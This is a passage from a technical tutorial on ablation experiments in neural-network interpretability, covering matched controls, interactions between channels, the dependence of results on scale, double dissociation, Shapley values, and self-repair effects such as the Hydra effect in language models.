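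For eight of the 16 constructs at the end of training, ablating the carriers does more damage than ablating any of the 320 random sets. For the other eight, at least one random set does as much damage as the carriers. Using 320 random sets is just enough for a single construct to reach significance at the 0.05 level after correction for repeated testing. The smallest possible p-value is $1/321$, and a correction such as Holm's multiplies it by 16, which gives 0.0498. The result is stronger evidence that carriers matter on average than that they matter for any given construct.

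### Channels that are merely large

Randomly chosen channels matched only by number and layer can differ from the tested channel in activation size, and that difference alone can produce a low p-value. Suppose a researcher believes that one of a layer's 200 channels marks the goal in a maze. That channel has an average activation of 10, and zeroing it lowers the solve rate by 1.0 point. Another 195 channels have an average activation of about 1, and zeroing any one of them lowers the solve rate by about 0.1 points. The remaining four have an average activation of about 10, and zeroing each one separately lowers the solve rate by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 points.

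Of the 199 other channels, only two do at least as much damage when ablated as the supposed goal channel, so $p = 3/200 = 0.015$. Both are among the four channels of similar size to it, and comparing it with those four alone gives $p = 3/5 = 0.6$. Damage in this layer depends on size, so the low p-value shows only that the goal channel is large.

Close matching can also leave too few controls. The example had only four, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.2 even if ablating the goal channel had done more damage than ablating any of them. This is less of a problem when testing groups of channels, because the available controls can be combined in many ways. A researcher can sort a layer's channels into bands by activation size, then build each random set by drawing as many channels from each band as the tested set contains from that band.

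Randomly chosen control channels should match the channels under study in average magnitude for zero ablation, and in variance for mean ablation, which removes only the variation. In both cases, their outgoing weights should also be of similar size.

In one comparison in Wilam's study, size may have inflated the damage. A neuron's ordinary spread depends on the kind of token and its position in the prompt, so the main analysis uses a separate spread for each of 20 kinds of position, while a cruder version uses one spread for all of them. At the end of training, ablating the carriers from the cruder version raised the loss by 0.73 more than ablating random sets did, compared with 0.40 for the main version. Wilam's explanation is that the cruder version includes neurons that are large only because of the token's position, and that ablating larger neurons does more damage. If so, a researcher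 who judged the two methods by damage would choose the worse one. However, the random sets matched the carriers only in number, so the cruder version might instead have found neurons that matter more.

Matching can also remove part of the importance that the researcher wants to measure, because training may make a channel important by giving it large activations or large outgoing weights. The matched comparison tests only whether ablating the channel does more damage than the size of its activations and weights would predict. Reporting the results with and without matching shows how much of the damage this size could explain.

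### Stricter controls for keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues made a strong claim that required strict controls. They looked for neurons with high activations on four prompts, which covered general knowledge, maths, programming and a task in another language. Zeroing a tiny set of these neurons, which they call keystone neurons, reduced the accuracy of every tested model to zero on four benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons was enough to do this.

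In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the set has 1,077 neurons, and each control in this comparison removed the same number:

| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Random, from the whole model | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Random, from the attention key weights only | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| Keystone neurons | 0% | 0% |

Choosing random neurons from a single module tests whether the keystone neurons matter only because they sit in a sensitive part of the network. Ji and colleagues ran this control for six kinds of weight matrix. The largest fall on the maths problems came from the attention keys, which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Ablating neurons with large weights did far more damage. These neurons, chosen without looking at the model's activations, account for most of the fall on the maths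 problems. A researcher who had used only the random controls would have wrongly concluded that almost all the damage was particular to the keystone neurons.

Ji and colleagues chose the keystone neurons for their high activations, but none of these controls matches activation size. A matched control would ablate other neurons that are just as active on one or two of the four prompts, but not on all of them. If ablating those neurons also reduced accuracy to zero, high activation would explain the collapse without any need for consistency across tasks.

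In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron's activation with its average over a response, and accuracy still fell to zero. The collapse therefore does not come only from removing a large constant, as it could under zero ablation.

Ji and colleagues also increased the size of the random sets. In the same Llama model, random ablation reduced all four scores to zero only when it removed 144,064 neurons, about 1,600 times the number of keystone neurons. This makes chance an implausible explanation for the collapse, but it does not show what the keystone neurons do. Zero on MMLU is lower than the 25% expected from guessing, so the ablated model was probably no longer producing answers in the required form. Removing neurons that the model needs for every task will do more damage than removing random ones, so this comparison could appear to support almost any claim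 about what those neurons do.

### A matched control that contradicts the claim

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) matched their controls to the ablated features by activation. They studied small networks that solve differential equations, such as the heat equation, and output a value for each point in space and time. They ablated features of sparse autoencoders to test whether a feature that tracks a physical quantity affects the solution only in a limited region.

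The score is the share of the space-time grid that contains 80% of the change caused by the ablation, so a lower score means a more localised effect. Each tested feature is compared with the 10 other features closest to it in average activation and in the length of the learned direction. The second criterion has no effect, because the training procedure gives every direction a length of one.

They then subtracted the average score of the controls from the score of the tested feature. By their definition, a negative result means that the tested feature is more localised. The result was positive for four of the six test problems, with an average of +0.032, so the controls were slightly more localised overall. Yet they count the positive results as successes and state in the abstract that the tested features outperformed the controls. The comparison with matched controls contradicts that claim,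 unless the formula and the caption of the results table both have the sign backwards.

The score also limits what the ablation can reveal. The ablated layer feeds directly into a linear output, so removing feature $k$ changes the solution by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k\big),$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $d_k$ is its direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the output weights. The factor in brackets is the same everywhere on the grid. The effect is therefore localised exactly where the feature is active, and the ablation adds no information about its location. Doubling the activation everywhere would not change the score either. Matching on average activation is more useful when the score measures the amount of damage, as it does in most ablation experiments.

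### Networks with randomised weights

Comparing a channel with random channels from the same trained network cannot show whether a finding depends on training. As a control, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole analysis, including the selection of channels, on networks of the same design with randomised weights. If these networks produce equally strong results, the finding may come from the inputs, the architecture or the method of analysis.

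Ranka and Chopra used their measure of illusion sensitivity to compare a transformer trained to remove noise with five copies that had random weights. The largest absolute value of $d$ was 0.711 in the trained network and 0.741, 0.422, 0.364, 0.130 and 0.098 in the copies. One of the five copies exceeded the trained network, so the permutation formula gives $p = 2/6$, or 0.33. Ranka and Chopra treat 0.741 as an outlier, but accept that they cannot attribute the effect to training alone.

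They also tested three random copies of the convolutional network from the ablation experiment. One exceeded the 0.5 threshold in the layer where they had measured the 43.8% reduction, so that layer's sensitivity to the illusions is not enough to show that the network learned it through training. In the attention weights of another layer, the trained network scored +0.952 and the three random networks scored −0.305, −0.678 and −0.167. The change of sign is more persuasive, but even perfect separation from three random networks cannot give a p-value below 0.25. They report these comparisons for the networks' responses to the illusions, not for the ablation effect.

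Wilam found that an untrained network can contain a lot of structure. For each construct, Wilam generated two sets of prompts with the same basic code patterns but different names and surroundings, then compared the resulting measurements across all the neurons. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the similarity was typically 0.98 or higher in the trained model, but it was still 0.71 and 0.72 in two untrained models. The model may therefore not have learned a pattern that recurs with new prompts. A linear probe on the hidden units of an untrained model could also detect whether a construct was present, with a median accuracy of 80.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

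An untrained network is a useful control for an ablation only if ablation can lower its score. An image classifier with random weights has an accuracy close to guessing, so ablating its channels can hardly reduce it. Any trained classifier with a channel whose removal hurts accuracy would show a larger drop, which makes the comparison almost uninformative. An internal signal, such as the difference between the two regions of an illusion, works better because it can be large even in an untrained network. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer gives a closer comparison than drawing new ones, since it keeps the overall size of the weights but destroys their arrangement.

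A finding can pass either test and fail the other. If training made every channel in a layer sensitive to illusions, the trained network would differ clearly from random ones, but ablating a chosen set of its channels would do no more damage than ablating any other set. Conversely, an untrained network with random weights may have one channel whose outgoing weights happen to be large. Ablating that channel would change the output more than ablating the others, on almost any input.

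## Interactions between channels and between a channel and a condition

Ablating one channel measures its effect in a network whose other channels are intact. The effect can be quite different when another channel is missing, and it can differ between kinds of input. Statisticians call both differences interactions.

### Two channels

Let $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ be the ablation effects of channels A and B, and let $E(AB)$ be the effect of ablating both at once. The interaction is

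$$I(A,B) = E(AB) - E(A) - E(B).$$

Calculating it takes four scores on the same trials:

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | $M_0$ | $M_B$ |
| A ablated | $M_A$ | $M_{AB}$ |

In terms of these scores,

$$I(A,B) = (M_B - M_{AB}) - (M_0 - M_A).$$

The interaction between channels A and B is the effect of ablating A when B is ablated, minus the effect of ablating A when B is intact. A positive interaction means that A matters more when B is missing. Swapping A and B gives the same number.

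Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions between MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. They used prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The score was the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the other years. Mean-ablating block 1 lowered the score by 0.374, block 2 by 0.517, and both by 1.107, so the interaction is $1.107 - 0.374 - 0.517 = +0.216$. They conclude that the two blocks have overlapping functions, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

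Blocks 0 and 1 had an interaction of −0.286. Block 1 depends partly on block 0's output, so it contributes less once block 0 is ablated. A negative interaction is typical of two components in one chain.

The extreme cases are easy to construct. Suppose an intact network always chooses correctly between two classes, and guessing gives 50%.

| Arrangement | Accuracy without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
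|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| The network needs both | 50% | 50% | 50% | −50 points |

A network can need both channels even when they don't form a chain. Amjad and colleagues describe two channels whose values the network has to compare. Neither feeds the other, but they give the same scores as a chain.

The score itself can also produce an interaction. A ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy can fall only to about 10% if it ends up guessing. If ablating either of two unrelated channels lowers accuracy by 60 points, ablating both can lower it by about 80, so the interaction is about −40 points. The interaction can also be positive. Suppose the logit difference on an image is 3, and ablating either channel lowers it by 2. Ablating both lowers it by 4, so the effects on the logit difference add exactly, but the answer becomes wrong only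 when both channels are ablated, which gives a positive interaction in accuracy.

Interpreting the sign of an interaction also requires the signs of the single effects. In the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied, silencing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points, silencing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, and silencing both raised it by 5.16. Measured as losses of accuracy, all three effects are negative, and the interaction is −1.57 points. The negative interaction here means that silencing both units raised accuracy by more than the sum of the separate gains.

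### Opposite uses of "redundancy"

Meyes and colleagues silenced pairs of units in the first hidden layer and looked for joint effects larger than the sum of the single effects. They call this redundancy, because one unit can still represent a feature when the other is silenced. The joint effect exceeded the sum by the most for units 4 and 16. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly with either unit silenced alone but wrongly with both silenced together.

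Counting such digits reveals interactions that the average can hide. For a digit that the intact network classifies correctly, the interaction is +1 if only the joint ablation causes an error, and −1 if both single ablations and the joint one do. If a pair of units produces equal numbers of both, the average is zero even though the units interact on many digits. However, the count is based on accuracy, so some of these digits may simply have had a margin large enough to withstand one ablation but not two.

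Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses the word for the opposite result, a joint effect *smaller* than the sum. The study ablated features of sparse autoencoders in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the changes in later features as Cohen's $d$. For three features, the redundancy ratio is

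$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

In seven triplets of features from the same biological pathway, the corresponding ratio averaged 0.75 for pairs and 0.59 for all three features. Across all eight triplets tested, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 comparisons.

These results are weak evidence that the features carry duplicate information. The features in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early feature may feed a later one, and such a chain also gives a joint effect below the sum. The formula also uses absolute values, so exactly additive effects give a ratio below 1 whenever their signs differ, and never a ratio above 1. For example, if ablating A changes a later feature by 1 and ablating B changes it by −0.5, the additive joint change is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

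### The interaction depends on the scale

Suppose an agent solves 90% of mazes when intact, 80% without channel A, 60% without channel B and 50% without both. Removing both channels lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points, which equals the sum of the separate effects (10 and 30), so the interaction is zero.

Many statistical models of success and failure use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. In log-odds, the four success rates become 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and 0, so the effects are 0.81, 1.79 and 2.20, and the interaction is −0.41. If the logarithm of the success rate is used instead, the interaction is +0.06. The same mazes and ablations therefore give an interaction that is zero in probability, negative in log-odds and positive in log probability.

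Geneticists face this problem when they delete two genes and ask whether the damage is greater than expected. The answer depends on a null model, a rule for predicting the double deletion from the single ones. Several such rules can be applied to the maze agent:

| Null model | Predicted success without both channels | Observed success of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add in probability | 50% | As predicted |
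| Each ablation keeps a fixed fraction of successes | 53.3% | More damage than predicted |
| Only the worse ablation counts | 60% | More damage than predicted |
| Effects add in log-odds | 40% | Less damage than predicted |

The 53.3% comes from multiplying 90% by the two fractions that survive the single ablations, 80/90 and 60/90.

Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev (2015), in *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks*, compared additive, multiplicative, minimum and logarithmic null models on simulated mutations. They chose the model whose predictions correlated best with the double mutants, and found that the best choice varied with the network, the outcome and the starting conditions. (Their additive model adds the two relative success rates without subtracting 1, so it differs from the one in the table. Their interaction score also has the opposite sign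 to $I$, since it is negative when two harmful mutations do more damage together than predicted.)

If researchers choose the null model by how well it fits the data, an interaction becomes a departure from the typical pair of channels. If most pairs in a layer compensate for each other, the fitted model could include that compensation, and those pairs would show no interaction. Researchers studying channels should instead choose the scale before seeing the results, based on what they want to learn. The solve rate is suitable for predicting how many mazes an agent will fail, while the logit difference is better for studying how contributions combine inside the network.

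Some interactions survive every rescaling of the score. Let $g$ be any function that preserves order, so that a higher score always receives a higher number. The interaction is zero on the new scale if

$$g(M_0) + g(M_{AB}) = g(M_A) + g(M_B).$$

Suppose ablating A lowers the metric while B is intact ($M_0 > M_A$), but leaves it unchanged or raises it once B is ablated ($M_{AB} \ge M_B$). Then the left side is larger for every $g$, so no rescaling can make the two sides equal. More generally, rescaling cannot remove an interaction if either channel's effect changes sign, or changes between zero and non-zero, when the other channel is ablated. If both effects keep their signs, some $g$ removes the interaction, as in the maze example.

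Both extreme arrangements in the accuracy table above therefore have interactions that no rescaling can remove. But this rule applies only to rescalings of the same average score. Switching from accuracy to the logit difference is not a rescaling, because accuracy discards the size of the difference. For example, the image with a margin of 3 has an interaction in accuracy that no rescaling can remove, but no interaction in the logit difference.

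### An interaction inside a single ablation

An interaction can affect the result even when the researcher ablates only one component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts. The original prompt $a$ resembles the earlier example about Mary and John, and the score is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated name. The counterfactual prompt $a'$ uses the same template but three different names, none repeated.

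A researcher can combine a component $M$, such as an attention head, with the rest of the network in four ways:

| | Rest of the network runs on $a$ | Rest of the network runs on $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ has its value from $a$ | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
| $M$ has its value from $a'$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ |

Counterfactual ablation measures the difference in the left column. The right column gives the effect of restoring the component's original value during a run on the counterfactual prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the ablation effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction:

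$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big].$$

INT is positive if the component contributes more when the rest of the network processes the original prompt. This is the opposite of the sign convention for $I$, which is positive if a channel matters more when the other channel is ablated.

The same head can rank very differently on the two effects. Head 9 in layer 9 is one of the name movers, which copy the correct name to the output. Restoring it raised the score by 2.575, the most of all 144 heads, but ablating it lowered the score by only 0.294, which ranked 12th. Its interaction was −2.281. Head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, showed the opposite pattern. Ablating it lowered the score by 1.082, while restoring it raised the score by only 0.020. The counterfactual prompt has no repeated name, so the later heads that use this information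 receive little of it, and restoring one head cannot make up for that. Using the restoration effect instead of the ablation effect would therefore still miss some contributions, though different ones.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|.$$

$\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. $\Psi$ is the function the later layers apply to the residual stream at that point to compute the score. The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ over the region between the four runs, which measures how quickly its slope can change. If $\Psi$ has no curvature, changing the component has the same effect whatever the rest of the network contributes, so the interaction is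 zero.

The limit explains why similar prompts tend to give small interactions. In a grammar task where the counterfactual changes a single word, ablation and restoration scores for GPT-2 small's heads had a rank correlation of 0.996. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three new names was 0.15.

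Using more similar prompts makes the interaction smaller but leaves part of the mechanism untested. When the names are swapped, the counterfactual still contains a repeated name, and the four induction heads, including head 5 in layer 5, drop out of the 26 heads with the largest ablation effects.

The bound assumes that $\Psi$ is smooth, which a ReLU network is not. But if ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the later layers, and the same units are on in all four runs, the raw outputs are linear over the whole region and the interaction between two channels in their logit difference is exactly zero. Interactions in the logit difference therefore come from units that switch on or off between runs. The earlier toy network, $y = \max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 8)$, shows this for the input with activations 11 and 4. Zeroing channel 1 lowers the output by 7, zeroing channel 2 lowers it by 4, and zeroing both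 lowers it by 7. The interaction is −4 because zeroing channel 1 switches the unit off, so also zeroing channel 2 has no further effect.

### Groups of channels

For three channels, the joint effect includes every pairwise interaction and one further term:

$$E(ABC) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).$$

The three-way term $I(A,B,C)$ is whatever the single effects and pairs leave unexplained. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for any set $S$ of components:

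$$E(S) = \sum_{c \in S} E(c) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

A set of $n$ channels has $2^n - n - 1$ interaction terms. A layer with 64 channels has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triplets. The single-channel effects add up to the effect of ablating the whole set only if the interaction terms are all zero or cancel out.

The expansion also casts doubt on Kendiukhov's conclusion that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated. Suppose three features each have an effect of 1, and each pair has the reported ratio of 0.75. Ablating two features together then has an effect of 1.5, so each pairwise interaction is −0.5. With no three-way interaction, ablating all three would have an effect of $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$, a ratio of 0.50. The reported ratio is higher, at 0.59, so the fall from 0.75 doesn't imply extra redundancy at the third order, at least when the three effects are equal.

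Interactions can be large enough to make a bigger ablation less harmful. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for the names task in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated this circuit, the other 118 heads, or all 144. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, with 95% confidence intervals over the 1,000 prompt pairs.

| | Circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
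|---|---|---|
| Other heads intact | 0 | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| Other heads ablated | 1.44 ± 0.08 | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is therefore −2.52 ± 0.08. Because the effect changes sign, no rescaling of the average logit difference can remove this interaction.

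The circuit's backup heads show why INT cannot replace an ablation of pairs. Earlier researchers had ablated the three name movers and found eight heads that then seemed to matter more, a form of self-repair. Four of the eight behave like name movers, and all four have a negative INT, which suggests that they would matter more without the name movers. But for three of these four, the interaction with the name movers was at most 0.02 in size, so ablating the name movers left their effects almost unchanged.

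Other backup heads did respond when the name movers were ablated. The ablation effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT was only −0.07. Head 2 in layer 11 changed from harmful to helpful, as its ablation effect rose from −0.36 to +0.24. INT measures how a head interacts with everything else at once, so it can be small even when the head interacts strongly with a particular group.

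Interactions between pairs of heads also revealed a chain. Four heads, called S-inhibition heads, reduce the model's attention to the repeated name, using information from nine earlier heads. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. The S-inhibition heads had positive interactions with two heads that push the model towards the wrong name. These two heads have negative ablation effects, so a positive interaction means that they do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing. Removing one S-inhibition head shrank the ablation effect of the more harmful head from −1.25 to −0.62.

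### A channel and a condition

A condition is any property of the trials that the researcher can vary or select, such as the class of an image or the difficulty of a maze. The interaction between channel A and two conditions is the difference between its effects:

$$J(A) = E_1(A) - E_2(A).$$

| | A intact | A ablated | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | $M_{1}$ | $M_{1,A}$ | $E_1(A) = M_{1} - M_{1,A}$ |
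| Condition 2 | $M_{2}$ | $M_{2,A}$ | $E_2(A) = M_{2} - M_{2,A}$ |

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a bed channel lowered accuracy by 15 points on bedrooms but only 0.2 points overall. Claims that a channel is specific to one condition depend on this kind of interaction between channel and condition.

This interaction is particularly sensitive to the scale when the intact scores differ between conditions. The intact Sokoban agent solves 99.3% of the easiest levels and 76.6% of the medium ones. If an ablation lowered both solve rates by 10 percentage points, the interaction would be zero when measured in percentage points. But the failure rate would rise about fifteenfold on the easiest levels, from 0.7% to 10.7%, and by less than half on the medium ones, from 23.4% to 33.4%. In log-odds, the drop would be nearly six times as large on the easiest levels.

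### Double dissociation

Suppose ablating a group of channels lowers accuracy on task 1 much more than on task 2. The channels may be specific to task 1, or task 1 may be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists deal with this ambiguity by looking for a second lesion with the opposite pattern. They call the combined result a double dissociation.

With two groups of channels, the pattern is that ablating group A damages task 1 more than ablating group B does, while ablating group B damages task 2 more. The fragility of task 1 cannot explain this, because it would make both ablations more harmful on that task. The general importance of group A cannot explain it either, because ablating group A would then be more harmful on both tasks. Each comparison is between two ablations on the same task, so the reversal remains under any rescaling of the scores, even if each task is rescaled differently.

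In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern with 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated every MLP neuron's importance with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two matched prompts by the gradient of the score. This approximates the effect of counterfactual ablation without running each ablation. They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,770 in Qwen2.5-32B, and measured the effects on tasks other than the one used to select them.

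The table gives the average fall in Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy under counterfactual ablation, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons, its tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Language and formal reasoning provide the clearest evidence. Language neurons hardly affect the reasoning tasks, and reasoning neurons hardly affect the language tasks, so neither general fragility nor general importance can explain the results. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Its own neurons did only 2.3 points more damage to its tasks than other domains' neurons did, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.066$). The difference was significant under mean and zero ablation, but under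 counterfactual ablation, across all six models that Han and colleagues tested, neither direction was significant for social reasoning.

The replacement value also affects the size of the dissociation. Mean-ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 6.2 points, compared with 19.6 under counterfactual ablation. The pattern across domains appeared with all three methods, so it does not depend on counterfactual values pushing the model towards a wrong answer, though much of the dissociation's size does.

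Prompt format could instead explain some of the damage within a domain. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks share a template with two worked examples, so ablating neurons that process the template could damage performance on all seven. Han and colleagues show that similarity between prompts does not fully explain which tasks share important neurons, but they do not report controlling for this similarity in the ablation effects.

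They also varied the number of ablated neurons in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons ablated | Fall on same-domain tasks | Fall on other tasks | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 |

Han and colleagues use the falling ratio to argue that the most important neurons are also the most specific. In percentage points, however, the interaction nearly doubles as they ablate more neurons. Both calculations are correct, but specificity is a ratio in the first and a difference in the second.

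Han and colleagues also illustrate the double dissociation with free text about a rubber band left in a hot car. Zeroing language neurons produced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing physical reasoning neurons produced fluent text with wrong physics. This is one example, and it zeroed the top 5% of neurons, which substantially lowered accuracy across domains in the accuracy tests.

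A double dissociation does not require separate modules. Suppose two tasks both use channels A and B. Ablating A lowers the score by 3 points on task 1 and 1 point on task 2, and ablating B lowers it by 1 point on task 1 and 3 points on task 2. This is a double dissociation, but it shows only that the tasks rely on the channels to different degrees. Only small cross-effects can support a claim that the modules are separate.

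### Shapley values

To rank channels, a researcher needs one number for each, and so must divide the effects of interactions among the channels. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by averaging over every order in which the channels can be ablated. For each order, the researcher ablates the channels one at a time and records how much further the score falls when channel A is ablated. The average of these falls is A's Shapley value, $\phi_A$.

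For two channels, A comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}E(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(AB) - E(B)\big] = E(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(A,B).$$

Each channel receives half of the interaction. In the example with two MLP blocks, block 1 receives $0.374 + 0.108 = 0.482$ and block 2 receives $0.517 + 0.108 = 0.625$, which add up to the joint effect of 1.107. With more channels, the Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the channels in it:

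$$\phi_A = \sum_{T \ni A} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

The exact calculation requires the score of every combination of intact and ablated channels, which for 64 channels is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, scores. A researcher can instead average over random orders of ablating the channels, but each order requires 64 ablated networks. With 1,000 orders, that is 64,000 runs over the test inputs, compared with 64 for single-channel ablations. Most of those runs are on networks with many ablated channels, where activations are likely to be off-distribution.

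Averaging can also hide opposite effects. Ablating the 118 heads outside the GPT-2 circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. If these heads count as one component and the circuit as another, the heads' Shapley value is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or about 0.18.

In the accuracy example above, if either of two channels is sufficient on its own, ablating one has an effect of 0 and ablating both has an effect of 50 points. If the network needs both channels, ablating either one or both has an effect of 50 points. The interaction is +50 points in the first case and −50 points in the second, but each channel has a Shapley value of 25 points in both cases.

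## Redundant channels and self-repair

A channel may be in use even if ablating it has only a small effect, because other channels may carry the same information or later components may compensate for the ablation.

### Two channels joined by OR

Suppose two channels both output 1 on images with a dog and 0 on images without one. A later unit computes

$$y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2),$$

and the network answers "dog" when $y = 1$. Half the test images contain a dog.

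| Ablation | Accuracy with a dog | Accuracy without a dog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Channel 1 set to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both set to zero | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Channel 1 resampled | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Both resampled independently | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The later unit receives the same information from channels 1 and 2, so zeroing channel 1 has no effect. Channel 2 still outputs 1 on every dog. It does not change in response to the ablation, so no self-repair occurs.

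Resampling shows that the network uses channel 1. On an image without a dog, half the replacement values are 1, and a single false 1 makes the network answer "dog". A researcher who tested only images of dogs would miss this effect, because channel 2 gives the right answer on all of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers of a language model can change in ways that offset an ablation. They studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of whole attention layers with outputs from other prompts.

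One experiment compared two measures of a layer's importance to the model's most likely answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that answer's logit through the residual stream, with every other layer's output held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers can change as a result. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it was expected to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

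In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it did in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, which they call erasure, and these blocks lowered it less after the ablation.

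At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP blocks erasing less, rather than from another attention layer compensating.

Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues' model had no dropout in training, so dropout is not required.

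### Single heads and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. For several models, they ablated heads on up to a million tokens and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

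Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the ablated head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

One mechanism they found is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head makes the stream shorter. The normalisation layer then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If no other component responds,

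$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, which is less than half the drop of 0.5 that would occur without the 2% change in scale.

The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, $S$ fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its intact value.

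They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but treat the figure as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restores 60% of a direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

This mechanism matters less in many convolutional networks because they use batch normalisation. At test time, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training, so an ablation does not change its scale. Layer and group normalisation calculate the scale from the current input, so an ablation can change it.

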